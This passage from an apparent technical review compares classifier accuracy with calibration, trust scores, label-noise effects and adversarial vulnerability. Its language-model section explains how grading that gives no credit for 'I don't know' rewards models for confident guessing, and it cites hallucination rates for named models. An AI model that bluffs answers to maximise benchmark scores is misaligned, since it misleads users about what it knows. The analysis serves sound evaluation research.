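On CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 was 17 percentage points more accurate than LeNet-5, but its ECE was more than three times as high. Nearly all of ResNet-110's calibration error was overconfidence. If the network was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was about 0.89, compared with an accuracy of 0.72.

Even these results don't show a strict trade-off. Stochastic depth, which skips randomly chosen layers during training, made ResNet-110 both more accurate and better calibrated. DenseNet-40 also beat the plain ResNet-110 on both measures. The trade-off appears mainly when the old design is compared with the new ones.

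To find the cause, Guo and colleagues varied one feature at a time:

- **Depth and width.** Adding layers, or adding filters to each layer, tended to make a ResNet more accurate but raised its ECE substantially. Even the smallest networks were somewhat miscalibrated.
- **Batch normalisation.** This technique rescales the values inside a network to make training easier. It slightly improved the accuracy of a six-layer network but worsened its calibration.
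- **Weight decay.** This is a penalty on large weights. With less of it, calibration got worse. With more, calibration kept improving well past the amount that gave the best accuracy, so a developer who tunes weight decay for accuracy alone will stop too early for calibration.

They do not claim that these features cause miscalibration, but the pattern is consistent with how cross-entropy loss behaves. This loss tends to keep raising a network's confidence after the network has fitted its training examples, and larger networks fit them more easily. In one training run on CIFAR-100, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the test loss rose, so the extra training made the network's answers more accurate but its probabilities worse.

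### How temperature scaling works

If a network gives class $k$ the raw score $z_k$, temperature scaling replaces its confidence with

$$\hat q=\max_k\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ is the same for every input. After training, developers choose the value that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on held-out examples. Suppose three classes have raw scores of 4, 2 and 0. With $T=1$, the confidence is 0.87, and with $T=2$ it falls to 0.67. The first class still has the highest score, so the answer and the accuracy do not change.

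This one number removed most of the calibration error on nearly every dataset in the study, and more flexible corrections were often worse. A method that fits a matrix raised the ECE of ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100 from 0.165 to 0.255, because it had too many parameters for 5,000 held-out images. Histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin, lowered the ECE but changed some answers, which reduced accuracy from 72.2% to 65.2%.

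After temperature scaling, ResNet-110 had a lower ECE than LeNet-5 on both CIFAR datasets. High accuracy was therefore compatible with good calibration. The usual training procedure had left the confidences on the wrong scale, and temperature scaling corrected most of the miscalibration with little computation.

However, the correction does little to improve discrimination. In a two-class task, it doesn't change the order of the confidences, so AUROC stays the same. It also needs held-out examples that have correct labels and resemble the inputs the network will later receive.

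### Later networks that are accurate and well calibrated

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison on a much larger scale, with 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Three families stood out as both accurate and well calibrated: the Vision Transformer (ViT), which processes images with an architecture originally designed for language; MLP-Mixer, which uses only fully connected layers; and BiT, a ResNet first trained on a very large set of labelled images.

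The larger of two ViT models had an accuracy of 88.2% on ImageNet and an ECE of 0.017. ResNet-152, from the 2017 study, had an accuracy of 77.7% and an ECE of 0.055, or 0.019 after temperature scaling. The two studies computed ECE with different bins, so small differences in ECE mean little, but the newer model's higher accuracy clearly did not come with worse calibration.

Within most families, a weaker version of the 2017 pattern remained. The smaller ViT model had an accuracy of 80.6% and an ECE of 0.010, so the larger one was 7.6 percentage points more accurate, but its ECE was 0.007 higher. In one family, ResNeXt-WSL, larger models were better on both measures.

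These results rule out a general law that calibration worsens as accuracy improves. Calibration does worsen slightly within most families, which is easy to mistake for a general law in a study of only a few architectures.

Minderer and colleagues also tested whether size or the amount of initial training could explain the differences between families. Increasing BiT's initial training set from 1.3 million to 300 million images raised its accuracy, especially in larger models, but had no consistent effect on ECE. For the smaller of two BiT models, ECE after temperature scaling was 0.0185 with both the smallest and the largest set. Training for longer had the familiar effect of raising accuracy and slightly worsening calibration. Minderer and colleagues conclude that architecture is probably important and speculate that doing without convolutions helps. This is reasonable, but they reached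 it partly by ruling out other explanations, and the families also differ in other details of their training.

#### The number of bins can reverse the result

The more accurate BiT models looked worse calibrated than the less accurate ones when the researchers computed ECE with few bins, but better calibrated when they used many.

A bin with few predictions gives a noisy estimate of accuracy, and ECE includes every gap between confidence and accuracy, even those due to chance. The study divided 40,000 test images into 100 bins of 400. Even for a perfectly calibrated network, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.020 in a bin with an accuracy of 0.5, and about 0.012 in a bin with an accuracy of 0.9. The noise therefore raises ECE more for less accurate networks. It is also as large as many of the differences in ECE within families, so a small difference is weak evidence that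 one network is more trustworthy than another. The comparison between families is more reliable, because it held for other versions of ECE and for the Brier score.

#### Choosing between accuracy and calibration

A developer may still have to choose between a more accurate model and a better calibrated one. Minderer and colleagues tested this choice in a setting like medical diagnosis, where a user accepts confident predictions and refers the rest to a person. Wrong predictions and referrals both carried a penalty. They compared a large BiT model with a smaller one that was about 8 percentage points less accurate but had an ECE 0.009 lower. The more accurate model had a lower total penalty at every referral rate up to 70%. The more accurate model also usually had the lower penalty in a closer comparison between models from two families, where it was 3 percentage points more accurate but the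 other model's ECE was 0.03 lower.

This is good evidence for preferring accuracy, but the test could miss overconfidence. It compared the models at equal referral rates and used confidence only to select the least confident predictions for referral, so a model could have overstated all its confidences without penalty. A hospital that instead accepts every prediction with a confidence above 0.95 would accept too many wrong answers from an overconfident model.

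### Two scores designed to measure trust

ECE describes a network's confidence over many predictions. Other researchers have tried to measure trust more directly, either for a single prediction or for a whole network.

#### Agreement with nearby examples

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, proposed checking each prediction against similar training examples. Their method first removes the most isolated training examples from each class, since these may be outliers. For a new input, it then computes

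$$\text{trust score}=\frac{\text{distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one}}{\text{distance to the predicted class}}$$

Suppose an image is at distance 2 from the nearest 4 and at distance 6 from the nearest example of any other digit. If the network answers 4, the trust score is 6/2, or 3. If it answers 9 and the nearest 9 is at distance 6, the score is 2/6, or 0.33, which suggests a mistake.

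Jiang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions and with enough data, the network probably agrees with the best possible classifier when the score is high and probably disagrees when it is low. Agreeing with that classifier doesn't guarantee a correct answer where the classifier itself is often wrong.

On five benchmark datasets with fairly few input features, the score identified both right and wrong answers better than the classifier's own confidence did. On images it gave little or no improvement, even when the distances came from the network's internal layers, and the result for CIFAR-100 was essentially negative. Distances indicate similarity less reliably when inputs have many dimensions.

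The advantage over confidence also shrank as the classifier became more accurate. *A Trustworthiness Score to Evaluate DNN Predictions* (2023) found the same with a different score on two image collections. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) presents a method that combines the classifier's output with information about neighbouring examples instead of choosing between them.

This trust score applies to single predictions, so it does not rank networks. The experiments don't show whether ranking networks by trust would give a different order than ranking them by accuracy.

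#### NetTrustScore

In *How Much Can We Really Trust You?*, Wong, Wang and Hryniowski (2020) proposed a trust score for whole networks. They started from the idea that people trust someone less for being confidently wrong or hesitantly right. An answer with confidence $C$ scores $C$ if it is right and $1-C$ if it is wrong, and the average over all answers is the NetTrustScore. They computed it for four image classifiers on 2,500 ImageNet photographs.

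| Network | Accuracy | NetTrustScore | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong | Mean confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V1 | 64.5% | 0.713 | 0.839 | 0.515 | 0.079 |
| ShuffleNet-V2 | 66.1% | 0.723 | 0.839 | 0.502 | 0.064 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 68.7% | 0.739 | 0.845 | 0.493 | 0.048 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.6% | 0.776 | 0.887 | 0.565 | 0.052 |

(The last column follows from the other figures.)

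NetTrustScore ranks the four networks in the same order as accuracy, but the order differs in the confidence columns. ResNet-50 was the most accurate but also the most confident when wrong. MobileNet-V2 was the least confident when wrong and had the smallest gap between average confidence and accuracy. A user worried about confident mistakes might prefer MobileNet-V2, even though it is less accurate than ResNet-50.

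The score itself is a poor way to find this out, because it usually rewards overconfidence. For an answer that is right with probability $q$, the expected score is

$$qC+(1-q)(1-C)$$

If $q$ is above 0.5, this expected score increases with $C$. A network that is right 70% of the time averages 0.58 if its confidence is always 0.7, but 0.70 if it is always 1. Wong and colleagues suggest raising $1-C$ to a higher power where mistakes are dangerous, but the best confidence for such an answer would still be 1. The Brier score avoids this flaw because its expected value is best when confidence equals the true probability.

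Breaking the score down by class is more useful. All four networks scored poorly on images they labelled "screen" or "monitor", two classes that are hard to tell apart, so the low scores may be due as much to ambiguous labels as to weak networks. ResNet-50 had the highest score overall, but some of its "screen" answers were among the least trustworthy.

### Language models

A language model assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Pretraining fits these probabilities to a very large collection of writing. Post-training then turns the model into a useful assistant, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards some responses more than others.

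Post-training can damage calibration. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's measurements for its model GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model's probabilities for its answers were well calibrated after pretraining, but less so after reinforcement learning.

The loss function helps explain the difference. We could take all the texts to which a model gives more than a certain probability, multiply those probabilities by a number $s$, and rescale so that all the probabilities sum to 1. If some $s$ other than 1 lowered the loss, further training would normally make that improvement. A well-trained model should therefore give this group of texts about the right total probability. This argument doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, which optimises a different quantity. It is consistent with the overconfidence of image networks, because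 it concerns the loss over all the text that the model might be given, while the image networks kept lowering their loss on training examples that they had already fitted.

#### Errors from correct training text

A model trained only on true statements can still make false ones. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gave an early proof of this for an idealised setting, and Kalai and colleagues extended it to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". The difficulty comes from arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which no pattern can predict. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

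The exact bound subtracts a correction that shrinks as the training set grows. With 100 million training examples and 365 possible dates, the correction is about two percentage points, so the guaranteed minimum error rate would be about 18%. The bound also subtracts the model's miscalibration, which creates a conflict between being calibrated and avoiding errors. Calibration here means matching the frequencies of text, rather than matching confidence to accuracy on questions. For example, a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise says "I don't know" never makes a mistake and could have an ECE of zero on the answers it gives, but it is a badly calibrated model of text.

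#### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage it. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit but may still score an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains falsehoods.

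Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it always guesses, its accuracy will be about 70%, with about 30 wrong answers. If it abstains when it doesn't know, its accuracy will be 60%, with no wrong answers. A ranking by accuracy would put the guessing model first.

The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the test instructions and subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. The expected score for answering with a probability $q$ of being right is then

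$$q-(1-q)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only if $q>t$. With $t=0.75$, a mistake costs 3 points. The guessing model would score 70 − 90 = −20, and the one that abstains would score 60. Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to adopt this rule, because a few specialised tests of hallucination would have little influence beside the many that reward guessing. They made the same case against accuracy-based tests in a paper in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

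The argument proves that guessing is the best strategy under this grading, but it does not show how much of the overconfidence in real models comes from the grading. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also attributes overconfidence to training on human feedback, which it says rewards confident answers whether or not they are right. Post-training does reduce some errors that models pick up from their training text, such as common misconceptions. It also does not necessarily leave models badly calibrated, since Rabanser and colleagues found better calibration in recent models.

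#### Reporting errors separately from accuracy

Some tests now report accuracy and confident errors separately. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%, according to the website Live in the Future. The hallucination rate appears to be the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right, because the two figures add up to more than 100% and so cannot both be shares of all questions. On that reading, GPT-5.5 would give about 37 wrong answers in every 100 questions and leave about 6 unanswered.

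The same site lists a hallucination rate of 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. At that rate, a model as accurate as GPT-5.5 would give only about 15 wrong answers per 100 questions. The figures illustrate that equally accurate models can differ greatly in how many wrong answers they give. Newer models have since replaced both, so the figures don't describe current products.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that greater accuracy alone cannot eliminate hallucinations, because some questions have no available answer. It adds that models can still avoid hallucinating by abstaining when they are uncertain.

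### Accuracy when conditions change

The strongest evidence that accuracy indicates trustworthiness comes from tests on unfamiliar images. Minderer and colleagues tested their models on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and pixelation, at five levels of severity. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as severity increased, but more slowly in ViT and MLP-Mixer than in the other families. Larger models were slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on ordinary images, but in most families they were better calibrated when the corruption was severe.

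The pattern also held for newly collected photographs, for drawings and sculptures of the same objects, and for images chosen because they were difficult for an older network. If no other model beat a given model on both accuracy and calibration on ordinary ImageNet images, then generally none did on the unfamiliar images either. On the unfamiliar images, more accurate models were also usually better calibrated.

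Part of this correlation is unsurprising, because random errors in a model's output both lower its accuracy and worsen its calibration. Some of the comparisons also pool several sets of images, and a harder set tends to make the same model both less accurate and less well calibrated. But the agreement between rankings on ordinary and unfamiliar images is harder to explain this way, so a developer can learn something from ordinary tests about how models behave in unfamiliar conditions.

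There are exceptions, such as the 50 copies of one classifier that D'Amour and colleagues trained, whose ordinary accuracy did not reliably predict their accuracy on pixelated images. Ordinary accuracy can show which of two architectures is stronger even when it can't show which of two copies of the same network is.

Calibration on ordinary images can also mislead. The EfficientNet-NoisyStudent family, whose training included label smoothing, was underconfident on ordinary images and appeared to become better calibrated as corruption increased. Most networks become more overconfident on corrupted images, and in this family that shift first cancelled out the underconfidence. After temperature scaling, its calibration worsened with corruption, as it did in the other families.

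Correcting calibration for new conditions is difficult too. Minderer and colleagues cite earlier work in which methods that improved calibration on familiar data did not necessarily improve it on shifted data. Penso found that methods for recalibrating a network without labels from the new setting often fail when that setting differs greatly from the training data.

### When accuracy is a fair proxy

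Accuracy is most useful as a proxy when the networks differ widely in accuracy and the new conditions resemble changes that researchers have already tested. Very high accuracy also limits overconfidence, though not underconfidence. If a network is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, and since confidence cannot exceed 1, the ECE cannot exceed the error rate. One network in the 2017 study read house numbers with 98.0% accuracy, so its ECE could have been at most 0.02 if it was overconfident in every bin. The measured value was 0.004.

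Accuracy is a poor guide when the candidates are within a point or two of each other, and a developer then needs to measure their performance under the expected changes. If people will read the confidence as a probability, the developer needs to measure calibration. If a system can decline to answer, the developer needs separate error and abstention rates, because the number of wrong answers matters as well as the number of right ones.

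## Experiments with noisy labels and inputs

Accidental errors in training data affect accuracy and trust measures differently. Moderate label noise may leave a network almost as accurate as one trained on clean labels, but make it underconfident or more likely to make mistakes when its input changes slightly. These effects depend heavily on how long the network trains and how many examples it has.

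### Two results that seem to conflict

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label and trained ordinary image networks on the result. One network reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels, with no change to its training settings. Its test accuracy was 9.8%, about the same as guessing, compared with 85.8% when it was trained on the true labels. On ImageNet, a network learned 95.2% of about a million random labels. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. A perfect score on the training set is therefore no evidence that the labels are right.

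A few months later, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) reported an apparently opposite result in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. They kept all the correctly labelled examples and added up to 100 randomly labelled ones for each. With 100 random labels for each clean one, a network trained on MNIST still classified 91% of test digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, with ten random labels for each clean one, the best network was 85% accurate.

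The MNIST result is less surprising given that the true class is still the most common label, though only barely. Of the 100 random labels added to each correct one, about ten are right by chance, so the true class gets about 11 labels out of 101 and each wrong class gets about ten. The flip rate is therefore about 90/101, or 0.89, just under the theoretical limit of 0.9 for uniform noise in ten classes.

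The two experiments also changed the data in different ways. Zhang and colleagues replaced good labels with random ones, so more noise meant fewer good examples, and at full noise the labels had no pattern left to learn. Rolnick and colleagues kept every good example and added noisy ones by reusing images. The same picture appeared once with its true label and many times with random ones, so no network could fit every label. Reuse does not fully explain their networks' accuracy, because attaching the random labels to new images gave nearly the same result. But that check could use at most 23 noisy images for each clean one, because it started from 2,500 clean images and MNIST has only enough others for that ratio.

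When the correct label is only slightly more common than each wrong one, a network needs enough examples to learn it. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels when each came with ten random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with fifty. Rolnick and colleagues suggest that corrections from random labels roughly cancel within a batch, which would explain why larger batches and lower learning rates helped. They picked the best of four learning rates at each noise level, so a developer who keeps the default settings may get lower accuracy. For the same number of examples, clean labels always gave better results than noisy ones.

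### The order of learning

Training time also helps reconcile the two results. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with between 20% and 80% of the labels randomised. Accuracy on clean validation images peaked early, before the networks had fitted most of the training labels, and then fell as they fitted the rest.

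*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) reports more exactly when fully connected networks memorise wrong labels. After five passes through data with 20% wrong labels, the network predicted the true class for 96% of the mislabelled training examples and had memorised at most 3% of the wrong labels. With 80% wrong labels, it still predicted the true class for 83% of the mislabelled examples. Test accuracy peaked between the third and sixth pass, and memorisation began around the tenth to twelfth. After 200 passes, the network reproduced 96–98% of the wrong labels.

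The gradient of cross-entropy loss helps explain why networks learn correct labels before they memorize wrong ones, as *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) describes. Each example pushes up the score of its labelled class with a strength of $1-q$, where $q$ is the probability the network already gives that label. Suppose ten of 100 examples in a ten-class task have wrong labels. At the start, $q$ is about 0.1 for every example, so the correct labels push with a total strength of 90 × 0.9 = 81 and the wrong ones with only 9. Once the network gives the true class of every example a probability of 0.99, the correct labels push with a total of 0.9 and the wrong ones with nearly 10, so the wrong labels dominate training.

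Networks often fit correct labels before memorising wrong ones, but not always. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), networks learning arithmetic memorised wrong answers before they fitted the right ones. Each training update used the whole dataset instead of a small batch, and a network trained the same way on MNIST showed a similar order early in training.

Memorising errors doesn't always lower accuracy. The models in *Reason to Rote* (2025) learned reasoning tasks from partly wrong examples, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. They learned the general rule first and the errors later. By the end, they reproduced nearly all the errors but still answered nearly all the correct examples and new problems correctly. In Nakkiran and Bansal's experiments with animal photographs, by contrast, models that memorised errors made similar errors on new images. This may be because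 an exact rule like addition is easier to keep separate from its exceptions than a visual category is, but these experiments didn't test that.

### Calibration under label noise

A network that learns the noisy label frequencies should be underconfident, with a confidence of about $1-p$, while one that memorises the labels should be overconfident. The same data could therefore produce either kind of miscalibration, depending on when training stops.

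The evidence for underconfidence is fairly direct. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) trained a language network to choose among listed options, such as which department should handle a support ticket. They altered some of the 2,818 training labels and tested the network on 1,065 other messages with unaltered labels.

| Training labels | Accuracy | Mean confidence minus accuracy | ECE |
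|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 86.9% | +6.6 points | 0.070 |
| 10% changed, uniform | 86.7% | −4.6 points | 0.064 |
| 20% changed, uniform | 83.5% | −12.3 points | 0.131 |
| 40% changed, uniform | 78.1% | −24.3 points | 0.244 |
| 20% changed to a confusable option | 79.4% | −7.2 points | 0.089 |

(In the last row, each changed label became the option that networks trained on unaltered labels most often confused with the right one.)

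With 10% noise, accuracy and ECE barely changed, but the network went from overconfident to underconfident. ECE does not show this shift because it uses the absolute size of each gap between confidence and accuracy. Mean confidence was 0.94 without added noise and 0.82, 0.71 and 0.54 at the three uniform noise rates. Multiplying 0.94 by $1-p$, where $p$ is the noise rate, gives 0.84, 0.75 and 0.56, so the simple calculation approximates mean confidence well here.

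Khan and Misri trained only one network for each kind and rate of noise. Their software also chose temperatures for temperature scaling using held-out examples with the same share of wrong labels, which would lower confidence by itself. But that cannot be the only cause of the underconfidence, because *ProSelfLC* (2022) found the same thing during ordinary cross-entropy training. With severe label noise, both a small and a larger image network had much lower confidence than accuracy before they began to fit the noise.

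The evidence for overconfidence after memorisation is less direct. Wu and colleagues proved that long training ruins calibration for linear classifiers with noisy labels. Several of the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on random CIFAR-10 labels reached a training loss of zero, which requires confidence near 1 on the training images. These networks were right on only about 10% of test images. Zhang and colleagues did not report the networks' confidence on the test images, but an average above 0.2 would mean overconfidence of about 10 points or more. Khan and Misri also trained on 143 unaltered examples for 54 passes instead of four. ECE rose from 0.067 to 0.206, while accuracy rose by two points, a gain that could easily be due to chance. This result supports the idea that repeated fitting harms calibration, but the experiment did not test label noise.

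A low ECE can also result from failed training. In *Learning Sign Language Recognition under Label Noise* (2026), one network that had learned almost nothing had an ECE of 0.0001. It gave every sign nearly the same small probability, and its accuracy was presumably close to that probability.

Label noise also affects the consistency of predictions. Two of Khan and Misri's networks, trained on unaltered labels with different random seeds, disagreed on 9.5% of test messages. The network trained with 10% noise differed from one of these on 8.1%, no more than retraining alone would produce. The network trained with 40% noise differed on 17.7%.

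### Estimating calibration from noisy labels

A developer with noisy training labels often has noisy validation labels too, which lead ordinary temperature scaling to lower the network's confidence too far. Penso extends the correction for a known flip rate to class-dependent noise. Let $\tilde M_i$ be a table for confidence bin $i$ that gives the share of examples with each combination of predicted class and recorded label. Let $P$ be the noise table, which gives the probability that each true class receives each label. The estimated true accuracy of the bin is the sum of the diagonal entries of $\tilde M_iP^{-1}$:

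$$\hat A_i=\mathrm{Tr}\bigl(\tilde M_iP^{-1}\bigr)$$

Penso tested this on medical images with 20% of both the training and validation labels wrong. The training procedure estimated the noise table from the noisy labels. The calibration errors below use bins with equal numbers of predictions.

| Images | Accuracy, clean training | Accuracy, noisy training | Error before scaling | After ordinary scaling | After corrected scaling |
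|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 85.3% | 84.5% | 0.034 | 0.123 | 0.026 |
| Skin lesions | 90.9% | 89.8% | 0.048 | 0.191 | 0.065 |
| Chest X-rays, balanced | 44.4% | 43.0% | 0.213 | 0.105 | 0.064 |
| Chest X-rays, all | 65.1% | 64.7% | 0.182 | 0.120 | 0.073 |

Noise reduced accuracy by less than 1.5 points on every dataset, but ordinary scaling with noisy labels made calibration several times worse on two of them. The correction always improved on ordinary scaling at this noise rate, though for the skin lesions the network was better calibrated with no scaling at all. At a noise rate of 5%, the correction did worse than ordinary scaling on the full set of chest X-rays, with an error of 0.128 against 0.059. More than 60% of those images belong to a single class, "no finding", and the method could not estimate the noise table reliably from such unbalanced data.

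*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) applies a similar correction to yes-or-no questions with several annotators. Suppose an annotator calls 10% of healthy patients and 80% of sick patients sick. Among patients to whom a perfectly calibrated network gives a 0.9 probability of being sick, this annotator will call 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 73% sick. The network would look seriously overconfident against these labels, and scaling it to match them would worsen its calibration. Subtracting 0.1 from the observed share and dividing by 0.7, the difference between the annotator's two rates, recovers the true 0.9. The method averages the corrected labels of several annotators, but errors in their estimated reliability carry over into the result.

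These corrections assume that, within a true class, the chance of a wrong label doesn't depend on the network's prediction. This assumption fails if hard images are mislabelled more often. Suppose the overall flip rate in a ten-class task is 0.2, but 0.4 among images on which the network has low confidence. If the network is right on 60% of those images, its measured accuracy against the noisy labels will be about 38%. A correction based on the overall rate will raise this only to 46%, so a perfectly calibrated network would look overconfident by 14 percentage points.

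### Small changes to the input

Memorising errors in the training data can make a network easier to attack even when test accuracy stays high. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) measured this in *How benign is benign overfitting?* using adversarial error, the share of inputs for which an attacker can cause a wrong answer with a change within a set size limit. "Benign overfitting" means fitting noisy training data with little loss of test accuracy.

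In a simplified version of their argument, inputs fall into $N$ equally common clusters of radius $\rho$, each cluster belongs to one class, and each of the $m$ training labels is wrong with probability $\eta$.

1. The chance that a given training example falls in a given cluster and has a wrong label is $\eta/N$.
2. The chance that a cluster contains no mislabelled example is $(1-\eta/N)^m$, which is at most $e^{-m\eta/N}$. The chance that any of the $N$ clusters contains none is therefore at most $Ne^{-m\eta/N}$.
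3. This is below a chosen limit $\delta$ once $m\ge\frac{N}{\eta}\ln\frac{N}{\delta}$. Every cluster then very probably contains a mislabelled example.
4. A network that fits its training labels perfectly gives the wrong answer at each of those examples. Every other input in the cluster is at most $2\rho$ away, so a change of that size is enough to make the network fail.

With 100 clusters, 1% label noise and $\delta=0.05$, about 76,000 training examples are enough to make every input vulnerable. The network could still have 100% test accuracy, because it might be wrong only at the exact mislabelled points, which an ordinary test set would almost never include.

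The conclusion holds for any classifier that fits the labels perfectly, but $2\rho$ is a small change only if the clusters are tight. Photographs of cats vary so much that turning one into another might require very visible changes. Sanyal and colleagues also found that real networks are more vulnerable than memorised errors alone can explain, and that removing the errors does not make the networks robust.

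Their experiments fit the argument. In one, they took a single image of a 0 and a single image of a 1, made 4,000 training examples by adding random pixel noise, and flipped some of the labels. When the pixel noise was slight, the network could not distinguish the copies well enough to memorise the wrong labels, and both test error and adversarial error stayed low. With more pixel noise, it memorised all the wrong labels, and over a range of flip rates adversarial error jumped while test error stayed near zero. Most successful attacks ended up close to mislabelled training examples, as the argument predicts. On the full MNIST dataset, label noise also raised adversarial error much faster than test error.

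Arpit and colleagues found a similar effect with a different measure. They counted the validation images for which a change of at most 0.3 on the 0–255 pixel scale altered the network's prediction, whether or not the original prediction was correct. The count rose sharply as networks went from fitting real patterns to fitting wrong labels. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) later showed theoretically that fitting noise can greatly increase adversarial risk even when the true rule is robust.

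### Which errors do the most damage

Class-dependent label errors reduced accuracy more than uniform ones in Khan and Misri's experiment. Changing 20% of labels to a confusable option lowered accuracy by 7.4 points, compared with 3.4 points for uniform changes. But ECE was lower with the confusable labels, at 0.089 compared with 0.131. Mean confidence fell to about the same level in both cases, 0.72 and 0.71. The confusable labels caused more wrong answers, which brought accuracy closer to confidence and made calibration look better.

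Rolnick and colleagues found that the kind of noise mattered much less. With 20 noisy labels for each clean one on MNIST, biased noise did about as much harm as uniform noise until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the right one. MNIST digits are mostly unambiguous and the training set was large, which may explain why the results differ from those on the small set of support messages.

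Real errors probably resemble confusable noise more than uniform noise. When Khan and Misri had an independent language model relabel their test messages, 3.5% of the new labels differed from the originals. On multiple-choice questions, 16 of the 33 differing labels matched the option used for the confusable noise.

Researchers have tested input-dependent errors less. Oyen et al. and Islam et al. showed that these errors can be especially harmful, but did not show how they affect calibration.

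Rolnick and colleagues added images of random pixels with random labels to CIFAR-10, and accuracy did not fall at any noise level they tried. Adding randomly labelled photographs from CIFAR-100 lowered accuracy about half as much as adding mislabelled CIFAR-10 images. Networks can presumably learn to treat random pixels separately because they look nothing like real photographs. Zhang and colleagues found that networks fitted random pixels faster than they fitted real photographs with random labels.

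Arpit and colleagues found lower accuracy with random inputs, but they replaced real images instead of adding to them, so their networks had fewer good examples. All these inputs were extreme, whereas blurred photographs or swapped table entries still resemble real data and may do more harm. None of these three studies measured calibration.

Training data written by other models can contain both kinds of error. A language model wrote Khan and Misri's messages, and a second pass answered each message without seeing the intended answer, then removed the message if the two answers differed. This filter cannot catch mistakes that both passes share. Rare categories can also disappear when the cycle is repeated. Suppose each new model learns only from 1,000 examples written by the previous one. A category that makes up 0.1% of the data has a 37% chance of being missing from one such set, and if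 it is missing, later models cannot recover it. Keeping the original data in the training set at every round prevents this loss. Random labelling errors may average out, so that a new model is more accurate than the one that labelled its data, but systematic errors pass from one model to the next. In this simplified picture, quality falls when unchecked model output replaces the original data, but need not fall when developers keep the original data and check new examples independently.

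### Remedies for accuracy and for calibration

Stopping training early prevents much of the accuracy loss that memorisation would cause, and Sanyal and colleagues found that it also reduces adversarial error. Under uniform noise below the limit, accuracy measured on noisy labels rises with true accuracy, so noisy validation labels can be used to decide roughly when to stop. The network is likely to be underconfident at that point, and the noisy labels can't be used to work out how confident it should be. In *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2021) refined early stopping by training the early layers for longer than the later ones, which improved classification accuracy.

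Arpit and colleagues found that dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, slowed memorisation without harming performance on real data, but this is also evidence only about accuracy, not trustworthiness.

Some loss functions reduce the influence of labels to which the network assigns low probability. In the sign-language study, one of these, generalised cross-entropy, gave the highest accuracy at 20% noise (46.2%) but also the worst ECE, 0.37 compared with 0.28 for ordinary cross-entropy. Another, symmetric cross-entropy, had the lowest ECE, 0.24. The study's conclusion that one cannot have both the best accuracy and the best calibration is too strong, because temperature scaling can change the confidences of the most accurate network without changing its answers.

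*ProSelfLC* tries to deal with both wrong labels and low confidence. It replaces each label with a mixture of the label and the network's own prediction, and gives the prediction more weight as training goes on. For an example labelled "class 3", if the network gives class 1 a probability of 0.95 and the prediction has a weight of 0.8, the new target gives class 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. The method also sharpens the network's predictions before mixing them with the labels. This should counter underconfidence, but it could also make the network more confident in its wrong predictions.

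Adversarial training, which adds inputs altered to fool the network to the training data, improves robustness but lowers accuracy. Sanyal and colleagues report that a network's test accuracy fell from 95.3% to 92.8% when trained with weak attacks and to 81.6% with strong ones, partly because it stopped learning rare but correctly labelled examples. Adversarial training only partly prevents memorisation. When they randomised 15% of the MNIST labels, an adversarially trained network did not fit 994 of the randomised labels. If they used all 60,000 images, about 8,100 labels were wrong, and the network still fitted nearly 90% of them.

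Recalibration corrects confidence but cannot restore lost accuracy or robustness. *LWCal* (2026) reports that a method designed for noisy labels improved calibration at noise rates of 10–30%, mainly for random forests, which are not neural networks. At 40%, the unadjusted probabilities had the lowest cross-entropy loss. Restoring both accuracy and calibration requires training and then recalibrating with methods that account for label noise, as in Penso's experiments. A developer who can get only a few clean labels should probably use them for recalibration. With clean validation labels, ordinary temperature scaling reduced the calibration error of the colon-tissue network to 0.017, even though 20% of its training labels were wrong.

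## Experiments with deliberately planted training data

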